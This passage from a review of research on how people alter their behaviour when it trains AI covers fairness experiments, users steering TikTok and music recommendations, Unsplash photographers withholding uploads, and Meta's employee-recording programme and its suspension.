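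Money alone does not explain the change. A purely selfish dictator in the risky-share group would have had w = 0.1, since only a tenth of her expected earnings depended on the receiver's amount. She would have chosen the selfish option in 80% of the games. But w was 0.16 higher than in the safe-share group when dictators were ahead and 0.29 higher when they were behind. The risk seems to have made dictators see the choice from the receiver's side. Klockmann and colleagues compare the situation to John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose rules for a society without knowing their own position in it.

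The evidence that concern for strangers played any part is weaker. The risk lowered selfish choices by 14 points when strangers were involved and by 6 when they were not, but with about 30 dictators in each group, that gap could easily be due to chance. Between the two groups that faced a risk, selfish choices did not differ significantly across all 30 games (p = 0.081), but they did in games where interests conflicted (p = 0.039). Dictators who were behind also gave the receiver's money more weight when strangers were involved (w = 0.25 against 0.12, p = 0.030). Both significant results weakened once the researchers corrected for the number of tests they had run.

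Dictators with a risky share also took longer to decide, averaging 13.9 seconds compared with 9.9 for those with a safe one. This is some evidence against the idea that fairness in training comes from quick intuition. But the risky arrangement was harder to understand, and dictators may have spent the extra time on the arithmetic.

### Sharing responsibility for the training

Most commercial AI systems learn from many people. *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2022) used the same 30 games to test how people behave when their choices are only part of the training data. The baseline group was the same 34 dictators as in the other paper. Their choices were the AI's only source of data, and they chose the selfish option 70.3% of the time.

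In another group, the AI learned from each dictator's choices and those of 99 earlier dictators, so each person supplied 1% of the data. Selfish choices rose to 79.2% overall (p = 0.025), and from 66.0% to 80.3% in games where interests conflicted.

A dictator who supplies 1% of the data has less reason to feel responsible for what the AI learns, but her earnings also depend less on it. Klockmann and colleagues separated these explanations with a group of 30 dictators who each trained an AI alone, but for a different pair. Their training could not affect their own earnings, yet they made the selfish choice only 70.9% of the time. The 1% group also had little to gain from the AI, but chose selfishly 8.3 percentage points more often. Based on the published averages and standard errors, chance would produce a difference that large about 3% of the time. This comparison also does not depend on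 the 34 baseline dictators, who might have been unusually generous.

In a fourth group, two dictators each supplied half of the data for an AI that affected both their pairs. Each dictator had half the influence on her own pair that she would have had in the baseline group, and half the influence on another pair, which received payments half as large. Her total influence on receivers therefore works out to three-quarters of the baseline level, yet selfish choices rose to 77.3%, nearly as high as in the 1% group.

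The researchers suggest that sharing the training gives people an excuse, much as each bystander in an emergency may leave it to someone else to help. If the effect depends on whether other people also train the AI, rather than on how many do, it may not get much worse as a system grows from a hundred users to a hundred million. But experiments have tried only two degrees of sharing, both with small groups.

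Before they learned what the AI had decided, dictators guessed how selfish its choices would be. Those who expected more selfishness from an AI trained by others tended to be more selfish themselves. This link was strongest among people who trained an AI alone for another pair, and it was not statistically significant in the 1% group. Klockmann and colleagues infer that people who feel powerless need no further excuse to be selfish. That is possible, but the analysis was exploratory and the link did not clearly differ between the two groups.

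### Why the two groups' results differ

In both the American and German experiments, people behaved about the same whether they trained an AI for themselves or for others, which was the only comparison the experiments had in common. Treiman and colleagues found no difference between the two groups. Klockmann and colleagues made the comparison by having dictators train an AI for another pair, and the results were 70.3% and 70.9%.

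The results appear to disagree because the studies made different comparisons. Treiman and colleagues had a control group that knew nothing about training, so they could measure the effect of training awareness. Klockmann and colleagues had no such group. They measured how behaviour changes when an AI that already affects people's own pair will also affect strangers. Their baseline dictators may already have been more generous because they were training an AI, in which case adding strangers would have had a smaller effect.

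There are two hints that this happened, though neither can replace a control group. The baseline dictators gave some weight to the receiver's money even when the receiver was getting more than they were, which Klockmann and colleagues describe as unusual. Dictators who supplied only 1% of the data, and so were closest to not training an AI at all, were also more selfish.

The German experiment could also have missed a real effect. Based on the published figures, adding strangers could have lowered selfish choices by up to 7 percentage points or raised them by up to 9. A fall of 7 points would be about 0.4 standard deviations, slightly larger than the effect Treiman and colleagues found in their first experiment.

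Other differences between the designs probably matter too. In the 2023 experiments the AI would make offers, so players who expected to face it gained by teaching it to be generous. The Frankfurt dictators knew that the algorithm would imitate them and choose on their behalf, so they gained by teaching it to be selfish. These incentives cannot be the whole explanation, because players in the 2025 experiments rejected unfair offers even when this hurt them both immediately and later. Another difference is that rejecting a $2 offer gives a responder the satisfaction of punishing someone, which a dictator doesn't get from giving money away.

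Generosity also cost more in Frankfurt. Participants there earned €13.17 on average, while rejecting every unfair offer would have cost an American player about five cents. The dictators who were told that the AI would affect a later pair of strangers also knew that the later dictator would supply half of its training data. Treiman and colleagues did not mention anyone else training the same AI, so their players could think that its behaviour depended on them alone.

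Together, the results suggest that people can change their behaviour when they train an AI even without a personal stake, at least when being fair costs them little money and they feel responsible. A personal risk can make them fairer still. A dictator game with a control group that isn't told about training would test this more directly than either research group's experiments have.

### Stakes, samples and social norms

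Treiman and colleagues acknowledge that their bonuses may have been too small for players to care about. Earlier research on the ultimatum game found that people are more likely to accept unfair offers when more money is at stake. Larger bonuses would show how much people will give up to train an AI, and at some point most would presumably take the money. But people give up very little in many real choices, such as skipping a video, so the five-cent experiments may resemble using an app more closely than a game for hundreds of dollars would.

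Neither research group studied a cross-section of the public. The American players did paid research tasks online and were 38 years old on average. The Frankfurt participants were students aged about 25, and economics was their most common subject. Studying economics was the only personal characteristic that significantly predicted how often a dictator in the first German experiment made the selfish choice, so comparisons between the two countries call for caution. It cannot explain the differences within each experiment, because the groups being compared were drawn from the same kind of people.

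A more serious limitation is that all of these experiments were about dividing money. Most people would agree that $5 each is fair, so those who want to set a good example know what to do. Treiman and colleagues point to the allocation of donated kidneys, where people disagree about how much weight to give to age, urgency and time spent waiting. People training an AI to allocate kidneys might all change their behaviour, but in different directions.

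People do not always want to set a good example. In 2016, Twitter users deliberately taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to produce racist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours. Good examples can also mislead an AI. Treiman told the St. Louis Post-Dispatch that people training a self-driving car might drive more carefully than usual, but that a car that never ran short yellow lights could be more dangerous in St. Louis, where drivers often run them.

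The experiments also made training much harder to forget than most products do. Players in the 2023 experiment saw the words "Offer used to train AI" 24 times in about six minutes, and the Frankfurt dictators read a detailed explanation of the algorithm before they began. Someone who accepts an app's terms of service may never think about training again. In the 2026 opt-in experiments by Treiman and colleagues, players who agreed to training without reading about it behaved much like players who had not heard of it. The effects of 0.36 to 0.69 standard deviations therefore better estimate how people behave when they are thinking about training than how they behave after a notice they barely saw.

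## Users who steer their recommendations

The players who trained an AI in the ultimatum game gave up small sums to influence a system they might never encounter. Someone who uses a music or video app has a more selfish reason to think about training, because what she does affects what the app recommends to her next. She might ignore a song she enjoys so that the app won't play ten more like it, which is a form of strategization. In two surveys, roughly half of respondents said they did this kind of thing, and one large experiment has tested for it by observing what people do.

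### The naive and the strategic user

Cen and colleagues start from two imaginary users. The naive user responds to each recommendation in whatever way she enjoys most at that moment. If U(Z, B) is her enjoyment when she responds to item Z with behaviour B, her rule is

choose B to maximise U(Z, B).

The strategic user expects to deal with the algorithm for T rounds and cares about all of them. She picks a policy, π, which settles how she will respond to anything the algorithm might show her. Her rule is

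choose π to maximise E[U(Z₁, B₁) + U(Z₂, B₂) + … + U(Z_T, B_T)],

where E means the total she expects on average, given what she believes about the algorithm. Her belief matters because her response in one round affects which item she gets in the next. With only one round, the two rules are the same.

Cen and colleagues use the example of a cat video, and some invented numbers make the trade-off clearer. Watching the video now is worth 1 to the user. She believes that if she clicks, the app will show her only cat videos from then on, which are worth 0.2 a round to her. If she scrolls past, she gets nothing now but a varied feed worth 0.6 a round afterwards. Her totals over T rounds are

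click: 1 + 0.2 × (T − 1)

scroll past: 0.6 × (T − 1).

Over three rounds, clicking gives her 1.4 and scrolling past gives her 1.2. Over four rounds, clicking gives her 1.6 and scrolling past gives her 1.8. She therefore clicks if T is 3 or less and scrolls past if it is 4 or more, while a naive user always clicks.

If she thought the app learned only from likes, she could watch the video without liking it. The model predicts that she will act on this belief even if it is wrong. She likes the video but doesn't want a feed full of cat videos, so her case differs from temptation, in which a person's impulsive and considered preferences conflict.

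A naive user behaves the same way whatever she believes about how the algorithm learns or whether she will see its later recommendations. Researchers can therefore look for strategization by changing one of these beliefs while keeping the items the same.

### The music-player experiment

Cen and colleagues changed both beliefs, using a music player they had built. They recruited 750 people online and analysed 657, after excluding those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved in extreme ways. Each person listened to music in two five-minute sessions, and could like, dislike, skip or restart a song or jump to another point in it.

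At the start, half of the participants read that an algorithm would learn their tastes and then recommend songs for them to judge. The other half read that the researchers would use their behaviour to learn what music the general population likes. In the first session, the researchers asked everyone to behave as they would on Spotify or Pandora. Before the second, some participants read that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others read that it would give more weight to listening time. The rest were only asked again to behave as usual. In fact, the player picked every song at random.

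The table gives the average effects in the second session. The first two columns of results compare people who read about likes or listening time with those who got no information about the algorithm.

| Behaviour | Read that likes and dislikes count more | Read that listening time counts more | Expected recommendations, compared with those who did not |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Likes and dislikes | 2.9 more | 3.0 fewer | 3.6 more |
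| Skips within five seconds | No clear difference | No clear difference | 3.0 more |
| Clicks on other controls | No clear difference | No clear difference | 6.9 more |
| Listening time per song | No clear difference | No clear difference | About a fifth shorter |
| Variation in listening time | About a sixth smaller (p = 0.06) | About a sixth larger (p = 0.06) | About a quarter smaller |

People who read about likes and dislikes used those buttons 11.7 times on average, and people who read about listening time used them 6.4 times. The ratio is about 1.8, slightly below the 1.9 in the paper's abstract. The model predicts more variation in listening time among people who want to communicate through it, because they should stay longer with good songs and leave bad ones sooner. The effects were in that direction, but they were not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for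 the number of tests.

The people who expected recommendations seem to have used the session to teach the system. They went through songs quickly and rated more of them instead of staying with the ones they enjoyed. The effect on ratings was larger among people who used services like Spotify more than once a week (4.7 extra likes and dislikes) than among the rest (1.5 extra, p = 0.03 for the difference), which would make sense if frequent listeners care more about good recommendations. People under 35 made 5.6 extra fast skips, compared with 1.3 among older people (p = 0.03). This age comparison is exploratory, because Cen and colleagues had planned to look at people under 25 but had only 72 of them.

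Demand effects, in which participants do what they think the researchers want, could explain part of the response to the instructions. As evidence against this, Cen and colleagues point out that people who read about listening time used the like and dislike buttons less, although their instructions didn't mention the buttons. But participants trying to oblige by concentrating on listening time might neglect the buttons too. Demand is a less plausible explanation for the effect of expecting recommendations, because each participant saw only one description of the study, and those who expected recommendations made more use of controls that no instruction mentioned.

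Both groups knew that the study would learn from their behaviour, so this second effect comes from personal benefit rather than training awareness.

Personal benefit made no detectable difference in the ultimatum game. The contrast may be due to the tasks. A player who teaches an AI to be fair can imagine she is helping whoever interacts with it next, but one more opinion about a pop song adds very little information about what the whole population likes.

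In the experiment, people responded to the instructions about equally whether or not they expected recommendations, which is hard to explain with the model. Someone who will never receive recommendations gains nothing by using the signal the algorithm favours, so the instructions should have affected her less. Those who expected none may have been following habits from other apps, as Cen and colleagues suggest, or they may have wanted to give the study an accurate picture of their tastes. In the second case, they adapted to the algorithm without hoping to gain from it. However, the estimate is imprecise, and the experiment could have missed a fairly large difference between the groups.

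After the sessions, 53% of participants said their behaviour had probably or definitely changed from one session to the next. People who reported no change also adjusted their use of likes and dislikes to the instructions, and they did not clearly adjust it less than the others. Some people may therefore steer without noticing, and surveys would miss them.

### Users' theories of how feeds work

Few platforms explain their algorithms in as much detail as the music player's instructions did, so users work out their own explanations, which researchers call folk theories. In *Recommending to Strategic Users*, Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023) asked 100 American TikTok users about theirs. Nearly 60% said they did something to influence their feed. For example, 21% made sure to watch the kinds of video they wanted more of, and 17% liked those videos or followed their creators. One person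 watched videos in the categories they wanted to the end, even when they were uninteresting, and skipped videos in the categories they didn't want. Another liked more comedy and animal videos when their feed got too dark.

The respondents also tried to guess which videos the algorithm would associate with each other. Haupt and colleagues asked them what they would watch to be shown more sport, and most chose videos about beard-cutting and weight loss. To be shown less make-up, most chose American football and weightlifting. More than half said they based their choices on which interests are traditionally male or female, and only about 10% on how similar the content was. People who steer this way are acting out a stereotype that they expect the algorithm to use, whether or not it does.

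About 30% said they would watch a wider range of videos if TikTok had a private mode that didn't record what they watched. Some wanted to watch things they found embarrassing, which is more about reputation than recommendations. Others wanted to explore, or to watch something once without getting more like it in their feed. This second group fits the model exactly, because they give up videos they would enjoy now.

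Cen and colleagues asked participants whether they ever tried to "talk" to an algorithm or "hide" things from it on the platforms they normally used. About 47% clearly described behaving strategically, 28% did not, and the rest gave ambiguous answers. One participant gave a Blink-182 song they disliked a thumbs-up during the experiment to get more punk. Others kept several accounts, or browsed privately to check something without affecting their recommendations.

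The 47% is a rough figure. ChatGPT classified the answers in ten separate sessions, and the share had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points across them. The question gave examples of steering and came just after an experiment about how algorithms learn. Both surveys recruited people who do paid tasks online, and the TikTok respondents were older than the app's typical user.

Some people also try to steer other people's feeds. In *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2025) surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms, and 32 said they had interacted with content, or avoided interacting with it, to influence what others would see. Users have organised campaigns of this kind to promote authors and creators they believe an algorithm suppresses.

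### Whether steering works

In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) used automated accounts in TikTok's mobile app to test the effect of steering. In their main experiment, an account searched for cooking videos, watched 25 of them, and then watched every cooking video that appeared in its feed. Cooking soon made up 44.5% of the feed, compared with 8.5% for an account that skipped everything. The researchers could also copy an account's viewing history to new accounts, which let them see what would happen if the same user behaved differently.

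In a test with six copies of a cooking account, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for the two copies that kept watching them and 16% for the two that skipped them. The last two watched each cooking video and then pressed "Not Interested". Their share was only 4.75%, so the button apparently outweighed the viewing. Fifteen later runs also covered fitness and sports betting, and in five of them the button worked only about as well as skipping.

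Unwanted topics often came back when accounts started watching them again. After skipping 200 videos, accounts that resumed watching the topic received more of it than accounts that kept skipping in all five runs for cooking, four of five for fitness and two of five for sports betting. This happened less often after accounts had used "Not Interested". Someone trying to give up gambling could undo much of their effort by watching betting videos for one evening, but someone who had changed her mind about cooking would want the feed to respond. Automated accounts have no preferences, so these tests can't distinguish the two cases.

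Other audits also found that fairly simple behaviour can change a feed. In *AutoLike* (2025), a program that could only like or skip videos pushed TikTok's feed towards a chosen topic and mood. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reports that watching some videos longer than others is enough. The same paper found that earlier audits were hard to reproduce and quickly went out of date, so the exact percentages may not hold for long.

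Steering by viewing is also hard to reverse. *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok* (2022) notes that users can withdraw a like or unfollow someone, but cannot "unwatch" a video. Someone who keeps watching a video because it disturbs her sends a signal that she can only try to outweigh later.

*How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2023) reports a 2022 audit that found YouTube's controls effective. Pressing "Not interested" removed 88% of the recommendations on an unwanted topic from an account's homepage, though it had little effect on the suggestions beside a video that was playing. In a survey of 300 American adults, 44% didn't know the button existed. Of those who did, 83% had used it to remove unwanted recommendations, or a little under half of all respondents. They also thought that "Don't recommend channel"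 worked better, but the audit found the opposite.

### The case that most users are passive

Many people don't steer their recommendations. Around 40% of the TikTok users surveyed by Haupt and colleagues said they did nothing to shape their feeds, and Kaplan and colleagues cite earlier research in which few people used the controls that platforms offer. TikTok's own control isn't easy to find, since users have to open the share menu or hold a finger on the video. The company's advice on shaping the feed is to "simply use and enjoy the app".

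Even people who say they steer may do it rarely. The surveys asked whether people had ever steered or generally did, and a person who once liked a song to get more punk may have skipped thousands of others only because they bored her. The audits measure how a feed responds to a signal, so they don't show how many people send one. The music experiment measured real behaviour, but only in participants who had just read instructions. A platform's logs may therefore contain much less steering than these surveys and experiments suggest.

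People can also retrain an algorithm without meaning to, so a change in their recommendations is not evidence that they were steering them. Luo (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, describes a field experiment on a short-video platform that ran a "sleep reminder" campaign to reduce late-night use. Late-night engagement instead rose by 14.75%, and overall use of the platform by 2.18%. Luo's explanation is that the campaign revealed strong demand for the content it promoted, which users' ordinary behaviour would not have revealed. The algorithm learned from their response and changed its recommendations, and the effects lasted for weeks after the campaign ended.

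Steering can violate the exogeneity assumption even when it fails, because a skip based on a mistaken belief about the algorithm can mislead the platform just as a well-informed one can. Users can reasonably complain that steering often fails and leaves them little control, but those failures don't make the assumption valid. A better defence is that some users are passive, though its strength depends on how often people steer, which the surveys didn't ask.

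### Why one algorithm's data can mislead the design of the next

In their theoretical paper, Cen and colleagues explain how steering can help a platform while its algorithm stays the same, but mislead the platform when it considers changing the algorithm. Their example uses horror films and comedies, and the numbers here are simplified.

An app sorts its users into those who like horror, those who like comedy and those who like both. One user enjoys 80% of the horror films and 60% of the comedies. If she clicks on everything she likes, the app puts her in the group that likes both and shows her an even mixture, of which she enjoys 70%. So she ignores the comedies, even those she would enjoy. The app then shows her almost nothing but horror and she clicks on about 80% of it, which means she enjoys more of what she is shown and the company gets more clicks.

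The company then considers a filter that would remove gory horror films and crude comedies. Of the films that remain, she would enjoy 40% of the horror and 90% of the comedies. The app's records show that she clicks on horror and never on comedy, so the company predicts that her clicks would fall from 80% to about 40%. But with the filter in place, she would start ignoring horror instead of comedy and would click on about 90% of what she saw. Because of its mistaken prediction, the company rejects a filter that would have been better for both of them.

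Cen and colleagues prove that reversals like this can happen. They also prove that a very small change to an algorithm can make predictions from the old data badly wrong, and that this can happen when the platform's model of its users is flexible enough to describe them closely. A more detailed model can even make recommendations worse. A user who got good recommendations because the app wrongly classified her as a pure horror fan loses that option once the app can distinguish her from one, and she may have to distort her behaviour further. These problems disappear with naive users. The proofs establish only that such cases exist, assuming users understand the algorithm perfectly, and not how often companies make this mistake.

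A company could test the new algorithm on some of its users instead of predicting their response, but it might still misinterpret what they do. People may press "like" more often because the recommendations have improved, or because they have got worse and people want to correct them. In the music experiment, one group used the like and dislike buttons nearly twice as often as another, although both heard songs from the same random pool. A company that looked only at the number of ratings could have concluded that the first group had more engaging music.

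### Minority tastes

Haupt and colleagues predict that steering will burden people with unusual tastes the most. In their model, an app first shows new users a range of content to learn what they like, and then gives each user the kind they seem to like best. The app has the same goal as its users, so none of the harm comes from a conflict of interest.

Their example has two groups of users and three kinds of content, which could be football, comedy and knitting. The majority likes football and comedy, and the minority likes comedy and knitting. A member of the minority enjoys, say, 90% of comedy videos and the same share of knitting videos. Each video she watches scores 1 if she enjoys it and −1 if she doesn't. If the app offers the three kinds equally often and she watches only the videos she enjoys, she averages 0.6 per video offered.

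But football fans watch comedy too, so every comedy video she watches makes her look more like one of them. Haupt and colleagues predict that she will avoid comedy altogether, which halves her average to 0.3. They also predict that she will watch every knitting video, including the ones she dislikes, which lowers it further to about 0.27. She accepts this because she cares more about the recommendations she will get later. Majority users can watch what they like.

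The second part of this prediction is less certain than the first. Under the recommendation rule in the example, the app already offers knitting to anyone who has watched neither football nor comedy, so a user who avoids both doesn't need to sit through bad knitting videos. She would have a reason to do so only if the app required evidence of interest in knitting before recommending it. Some people do report behaving this way, such as a TikTok user in the survey who made sure to interact with videos of the types they wanted, even when they didn't much like the particular video.

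Exaggeration also harms the rest of the group. When knitters avoid comedy, the app learns that knitters don't like comedy, and someone who watches some comedy is then less likely to be recognised as a knitter. Haupt and colleagues prove that, with two types of user, every member of a group that exaggerates would be at least as well off if the whole group stopped. In the example, the app could do nearly as well by dropping personalisation and showing everyone comedy. People would enjoy 90% of the videos and have no reason to pretend.

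They propose three remedies. The app could assume that minorities are larger than its data suggest, although it would then mistake more majority users for members of a minority. It could promise to ignore what people do with mainstream content, so that a knitter could watch comedy without affecting her recommendations, but it would lose some information about her. Or it could show new users videos that reveal more about their tastes or that more of them will enjoy. The second remedy works only if users know about the promise and believe it.

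Fedorova and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion about minorities by studying people who steer on behalf of others. Many recommenders predict one person's tastes from those of similar people and keep only the strongest patterns in the data. If few people like knitting, that pattern may be too weak to be kept, and knitters will be shown football videos instead. A group of football fans could strengthen the pattern by deliberately watching knitting videos. They would have to watch enough for the algorithm to detect the pattern, but not so many that it classified them as knitters.

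Fedorova and colleagues tested the idea on records from Goodreads, a website where people log the books they read. They trained a small language model to recommend young-adult books, first on the real records and then on versions in which 80% of the readers of popular books also promoted ten little-known ones. Training on the altered records significantly improved recommendations for readers with niche tastes and hardly reduced the model's overall accuracy. The test is evidence that collective steering can work, but it is weaker evidence that existing campaigns do, because a real campaign would struggle to recruit 80% of the readers of popular books.

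## Withholding, leaving and sabotage

Unlike people who steer their recommendations, some people would rather the system learned nothing from them, or learned the wrong thing. The best evidence that AI training makes people contribute less comes from a photography website. There is more evidence that office workers and chatbot users object to such training than that they change their behaviour.

### Photographers who uploaded less

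Photographers on Unsplash let anyone use their pictures free of charge. In the summer of 2020, the site released a dataset of 25,000 of these pictures for training AI, including commercial systems. Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data*, compared photographers whose work was in the dataset with photographers whose work was not. The two groups had behaved similarly before the release. With U for the average number of uploads, the effect of being included is

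(U after − U before, included group) − (U after − U before, comparison group).

The subtraction removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as the pandemic. Suppose that before the release both groups uploaded 10 pictures a month, and that afterwards the comparison group uploaded 8 and the included group 4.8. The included group's uploads fell by 5.2 and the comparison group's by 2, so the effect is a loss of 3.2 pictures a month, or 40% of the 8 that the included photographers would otherwise have uploaded.

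The real fall was also around 40%, according to Esade's *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on*, a summary from the university of one of the researchers. Photographers who were included were also significantly more likely to leave the site. Esade also reports that the release made new images on the site about 4% less varied and 2.5% more repetitive over three years. The 2025 version of the paper gives different figures for variety, so Esade's are only a rough guide.

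Photographers whose pictures were in the dataset may have uploaded less for reasons unrelated to AI. Unsplash did not choose them at random, and photographers good enough to be included might soon have found paid work elsewhere. But several details suggest they were reacting to the training. The fall in uploads was larger among photographers with more pictures in the dataset, and it grew after August 2022, when image generators such as Stable Diffusion became widely available. The photographers did not post noticeably more or less on Instagram, so they had not simply lost interest in sharing pictures or moved them there.

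The study measures the effect of being included in the dataset, not of knowing about it. Some photographers may never have found out that they were included. If only half knew and the rest uploaded as before, those who knew must have cut their uploads by about 80% to produce an average fall of 40%. Photographers in the comparison group may also have heard about the release and become more cautious, which would make the comparison understate the effect.

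### Hiding answers from an algorithm

Withholding one particular fact is harder than contributing less, because an algorithm can often infer what people hide from what they reveal. Economists tested how well people can withhold a fact in an online experiment with 970 participants in the United States. Each participant answered six two-choice questions, such as whether they had children and whether they preferred chocolate or vanilla ice cream. In each of four rounds, they then tried to stop a classifier, an algorithm that sorts people into categories, from guessing one of their answers. They could hide any of the six answers but could not lie.

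Hiding an answer cost 20 pence, and a confident correct guess by the algorithm cost much more. A participant's payment for a round was

£3.20 − £0.20 × (number of answers hidden) − £2 × (probability the algorithm gave to her true answer).

Participants always earned more by hiding the answer that the algorithm was trying to guess. Whether to hide anything else depended on how closely they resembled other people. Suppose the algorithm estimates that half of all people are married, but that three-quarters of people with children are. A married mother who hides only her marital status gets £1.50, and she gets £1.80 if she also hides that she has children. An unmarried mother who hides her marital status gets £2.50 if she reveals that she has children and £1.80 if she doesn't, because knowing about the children will probably lead the algorithm to guess that she is married.

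Half of the participants read only that the algorithm would use the answers they revealed. The rest also read that it had learned from about 500 earlier participants which answers tend to go together. The researchers expected this explanation to help, but it made participants less likely to make the best choice.

| Answer to protect | Other answer that gives it away | Best choice without explanation | Best choice with explanation |
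| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Favourite ice cream | None | 50.1% | 36.5% |
| Time spent listening to music | None | 42.6% | 31.6% |
| Marital status | Having children | 34.4% | 32.1% |
| Opinion of nuclear power | Gender | 22.0% | 22.9% |
| All four | | 37.3% | 30.8% |

People who read the explanation looked for connections that did not exist. The explanation may have encouraged this with its example that the algorithm could find out whether women listened to more music than men. But the example can't account for the whole effect, because the fall was even larger for ice cream.

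On nuclear power, the explanation helped some participants and hurt others. With it, more people realised that gender was a clue (32% compared with 21%), and more hid their gender. But hiding it helped only those who fitted the pattern, men in favour and women against. A woman who supported nuclear power did better by revealing her gender, because the algorithm would then guess her view incorrectly. Participants apparently learned that gender affected the guess, but not in which direction.

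People could choose badly in this game without losing privacy. Someone who hid her gender to protect her taste in ice cream wasted 20 pence but revealed nothing. With the explanation, people hid slightly more answers on average (1.97 rather than 1.88), though chance could explain the difference (p = 0.064).

The participants were not training the algorithm, which had already learned from other people, so the experiment did not test their willingness to train one. It does show that withholding has limits, because a person who refuses to contribute data can still be easy to classify if enough people like her have done so.

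### Meta's recordings of its staff

It is harder for employees to stop using their work computers than for photographers to stop uploading pictures. In April 2026, Meta told its American staff that it would record their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes and take screenshots, according to Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026). The programme, called the Model Capability Initiative, was meant to train AI agents to operate computers. Meta said its models were still poor at simple tasks such as choosing from dropdown menus. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, told staff that models learn from watching very clever people work, and that Meta's employees were cleverer than the people it could otherwise hire for the purpose.

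When an employee asked how to opt out, Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, replied that there was "no option to opt out of this on your work provided laptop". In a memo, Bosworth described a future in which agents "primarily do the work" while people direct and review them. Meta also announced in April that it would cut about a tenth of its workforce, and did so in May.

Staff responded with a petition, which had more than 1,500 signatures by early June. Meta then let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption, according to a memo seen by the BBC and cited in *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (Toohey, 2026). In *'We have heard your concerns'*, Hale (2026) thought Meta was unlikely to grant every request for a permanent exemption. The pauses were for sensitive tasks, so employees had to notice that something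 was private before they opened it. The petitioners continued to demand that Meta scrap the programme.

On 22 June, a Meta engineer warned colleagues that anyone in the company could read data from the programme. WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program* reports that the warning covered 45,000 database tables. The tables included private conversations, information about staff performance and the full text of prompts. Meta said it had no indication that employees had accessed the data improperly. The Next Web's *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (2026) reports that Meta suspended the programme the same day while it investigated. A former employee who had campaigned against the recording told WIRED, in *Meta Pauses Employee-Tracking Program Following Internal Data Leak*, that staff had expected such a lapse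 and that managers had ignored their warnings.

The petition gathered more than 1,800 signatures. The programme was still suspended in mid-September, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026), which relays Business Insider's reporting. Meta said that participation would be optional if it brought the programme back. It had not said whether it ever trained a model on the recordings, and Token Runner found in late October that accounts of this still conflicted.

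The reports on this case document a protest, but none compares what employees did before and after the recording began, or counts how many used the pauses. Some employees may have moved private conversations to their phones or avoided showing the software how they did difficult tasks. Others may have worked more diligently because their employer had just announced job cuts and was recording their screens. Most may have forgotten about the recording by the second week.

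Meta's own logs could partly answer this. They would show when people paused the recording but not what they did during the pause, and Meta presumably has no equally detailed logs from before April for comparison. A company could measure the change by announcing the programme to different teams at different times and comparing work it already tracked, such as finished code.

### Holding back from chatbots

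The exposed prompts show that people also tell AI systems things they would not tell their colleagues. An employee might ask a chatbot to help her reply to a manager she dislikes, or to explain something she was supposed to know already. If she learns that her conversations may become training data, she can stop asking or ask in vaguer terms. She then faces much the same trade-off as the participants who paid 20 pence to hide an answer, because a chatbot usually gives worse advice when it has less information about the problem.

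Neither the Unsplash study nor the Meta case measures how much people leave out of such conversations, and surveys would be a poor substitute. Researchers have long observed a "privacy paradox", in which people say they care about privacy but give away personal information for small, immediate benefits. Many people might say they censor themselves with chatbots but still paste in a medical report to find out what it means.

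A direct experiment would have people discuss the same problem with a chatbot after reading different notices. One group would read that the conversation will train an AI, a second that a person may read it, and a third that the company will delete it. Researchers could then count the personal details in each conversation. The second group is needed because a notice about training may make people imagine an employee reading their messages. If the first two groups held back equally, their concern might have little to do with training.

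### Teaching an AI the wrong thing

People who can't or won't withhold their data can try to make it harmful instead. The best-known example is Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users turned racist and antisemitic in 2016. Microsoft had told people that Tay would get smarter the more they chatted with it, so they knew their messages could change its behaviour. The company blamed a coordinated attack by a small group of users.

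Tay is weaker evidence of sabotaged training than its reputation suggests. Users produced some of the worst messages by telling the bot to repeat what they said, which a program can do without learning anything. It's not publicly known how much of the rest came from Tay's training on conversations with users.

The saboteurs also had little in common with Meta's petitioners. Nothing suggests that they objected to training an AI, and many seem to have found it funny. They could act anonymously, lost nothing by it, and saw the results within seconds. An employee who deliberately clicked on the wrong menus would slow down her own work while her employer recorded it, and she would never find out whether her clicks had affected a model. Employees like her have more reason to resent the training than the Twitter users had, but far less opportunity to sabotage it.

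### Objection, exposure and replacement

People who withhold data may object to the training itself, perhaps because nobody asked or paid them. They may fear that other people will see what the system records, or that the AI will take their job. Meta's employees expressed all of these concerns. The petition cited privacy, consent and trust, according to Bianews' *Meta暂停监控训练员工键盘鼠标行为* (2026), a Chinese account of the Guardian's reporting. Business Standard adds that staff worried that the system would record passwords, credit card details and immigration documents, and that some feared the data would help to build their replacements. We can't tell from the number of signatures which concern mattered most, or whether the same people had all of them.

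The Unsplash study comes closest to separating these motives because it largely rules out fear of exposure. The photographers had already published their pictures for anyone to see and use, so if they were reacting to the AI, they must have minded something about the AI itself.

It is harder to tell whether they objected to the training or feared competition from it. Professionals reacted more strongly than casual contributors, and the response grew once AI could generate convincing pictures, which both suggest fear of competition. But professionals may also feel more strongly that companies should pay for their work, and the new image generators made more people aware of AI training. Included photographers were three times as likely to join Unsplash+, a paid service that does not allow AI training on its images. They may have joined for the protection or for the money, and the researchers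 did not ask which.

An experiment could separate people's motives for withholding their data by offering them different guarantees. The table shows the expected response of an employee who has only one of these motives.

| Guarantee | Objects to the training | Fears exposure | Fears replacement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No person will ever see the recordings | Still withholds | Shares more | Still withholds |
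| No AI will ever do her job | Still withholds | Still withholds | Shares more |
| The company will keep the recordings but never train AI on them | Shares more | Still withholds | Shares more |

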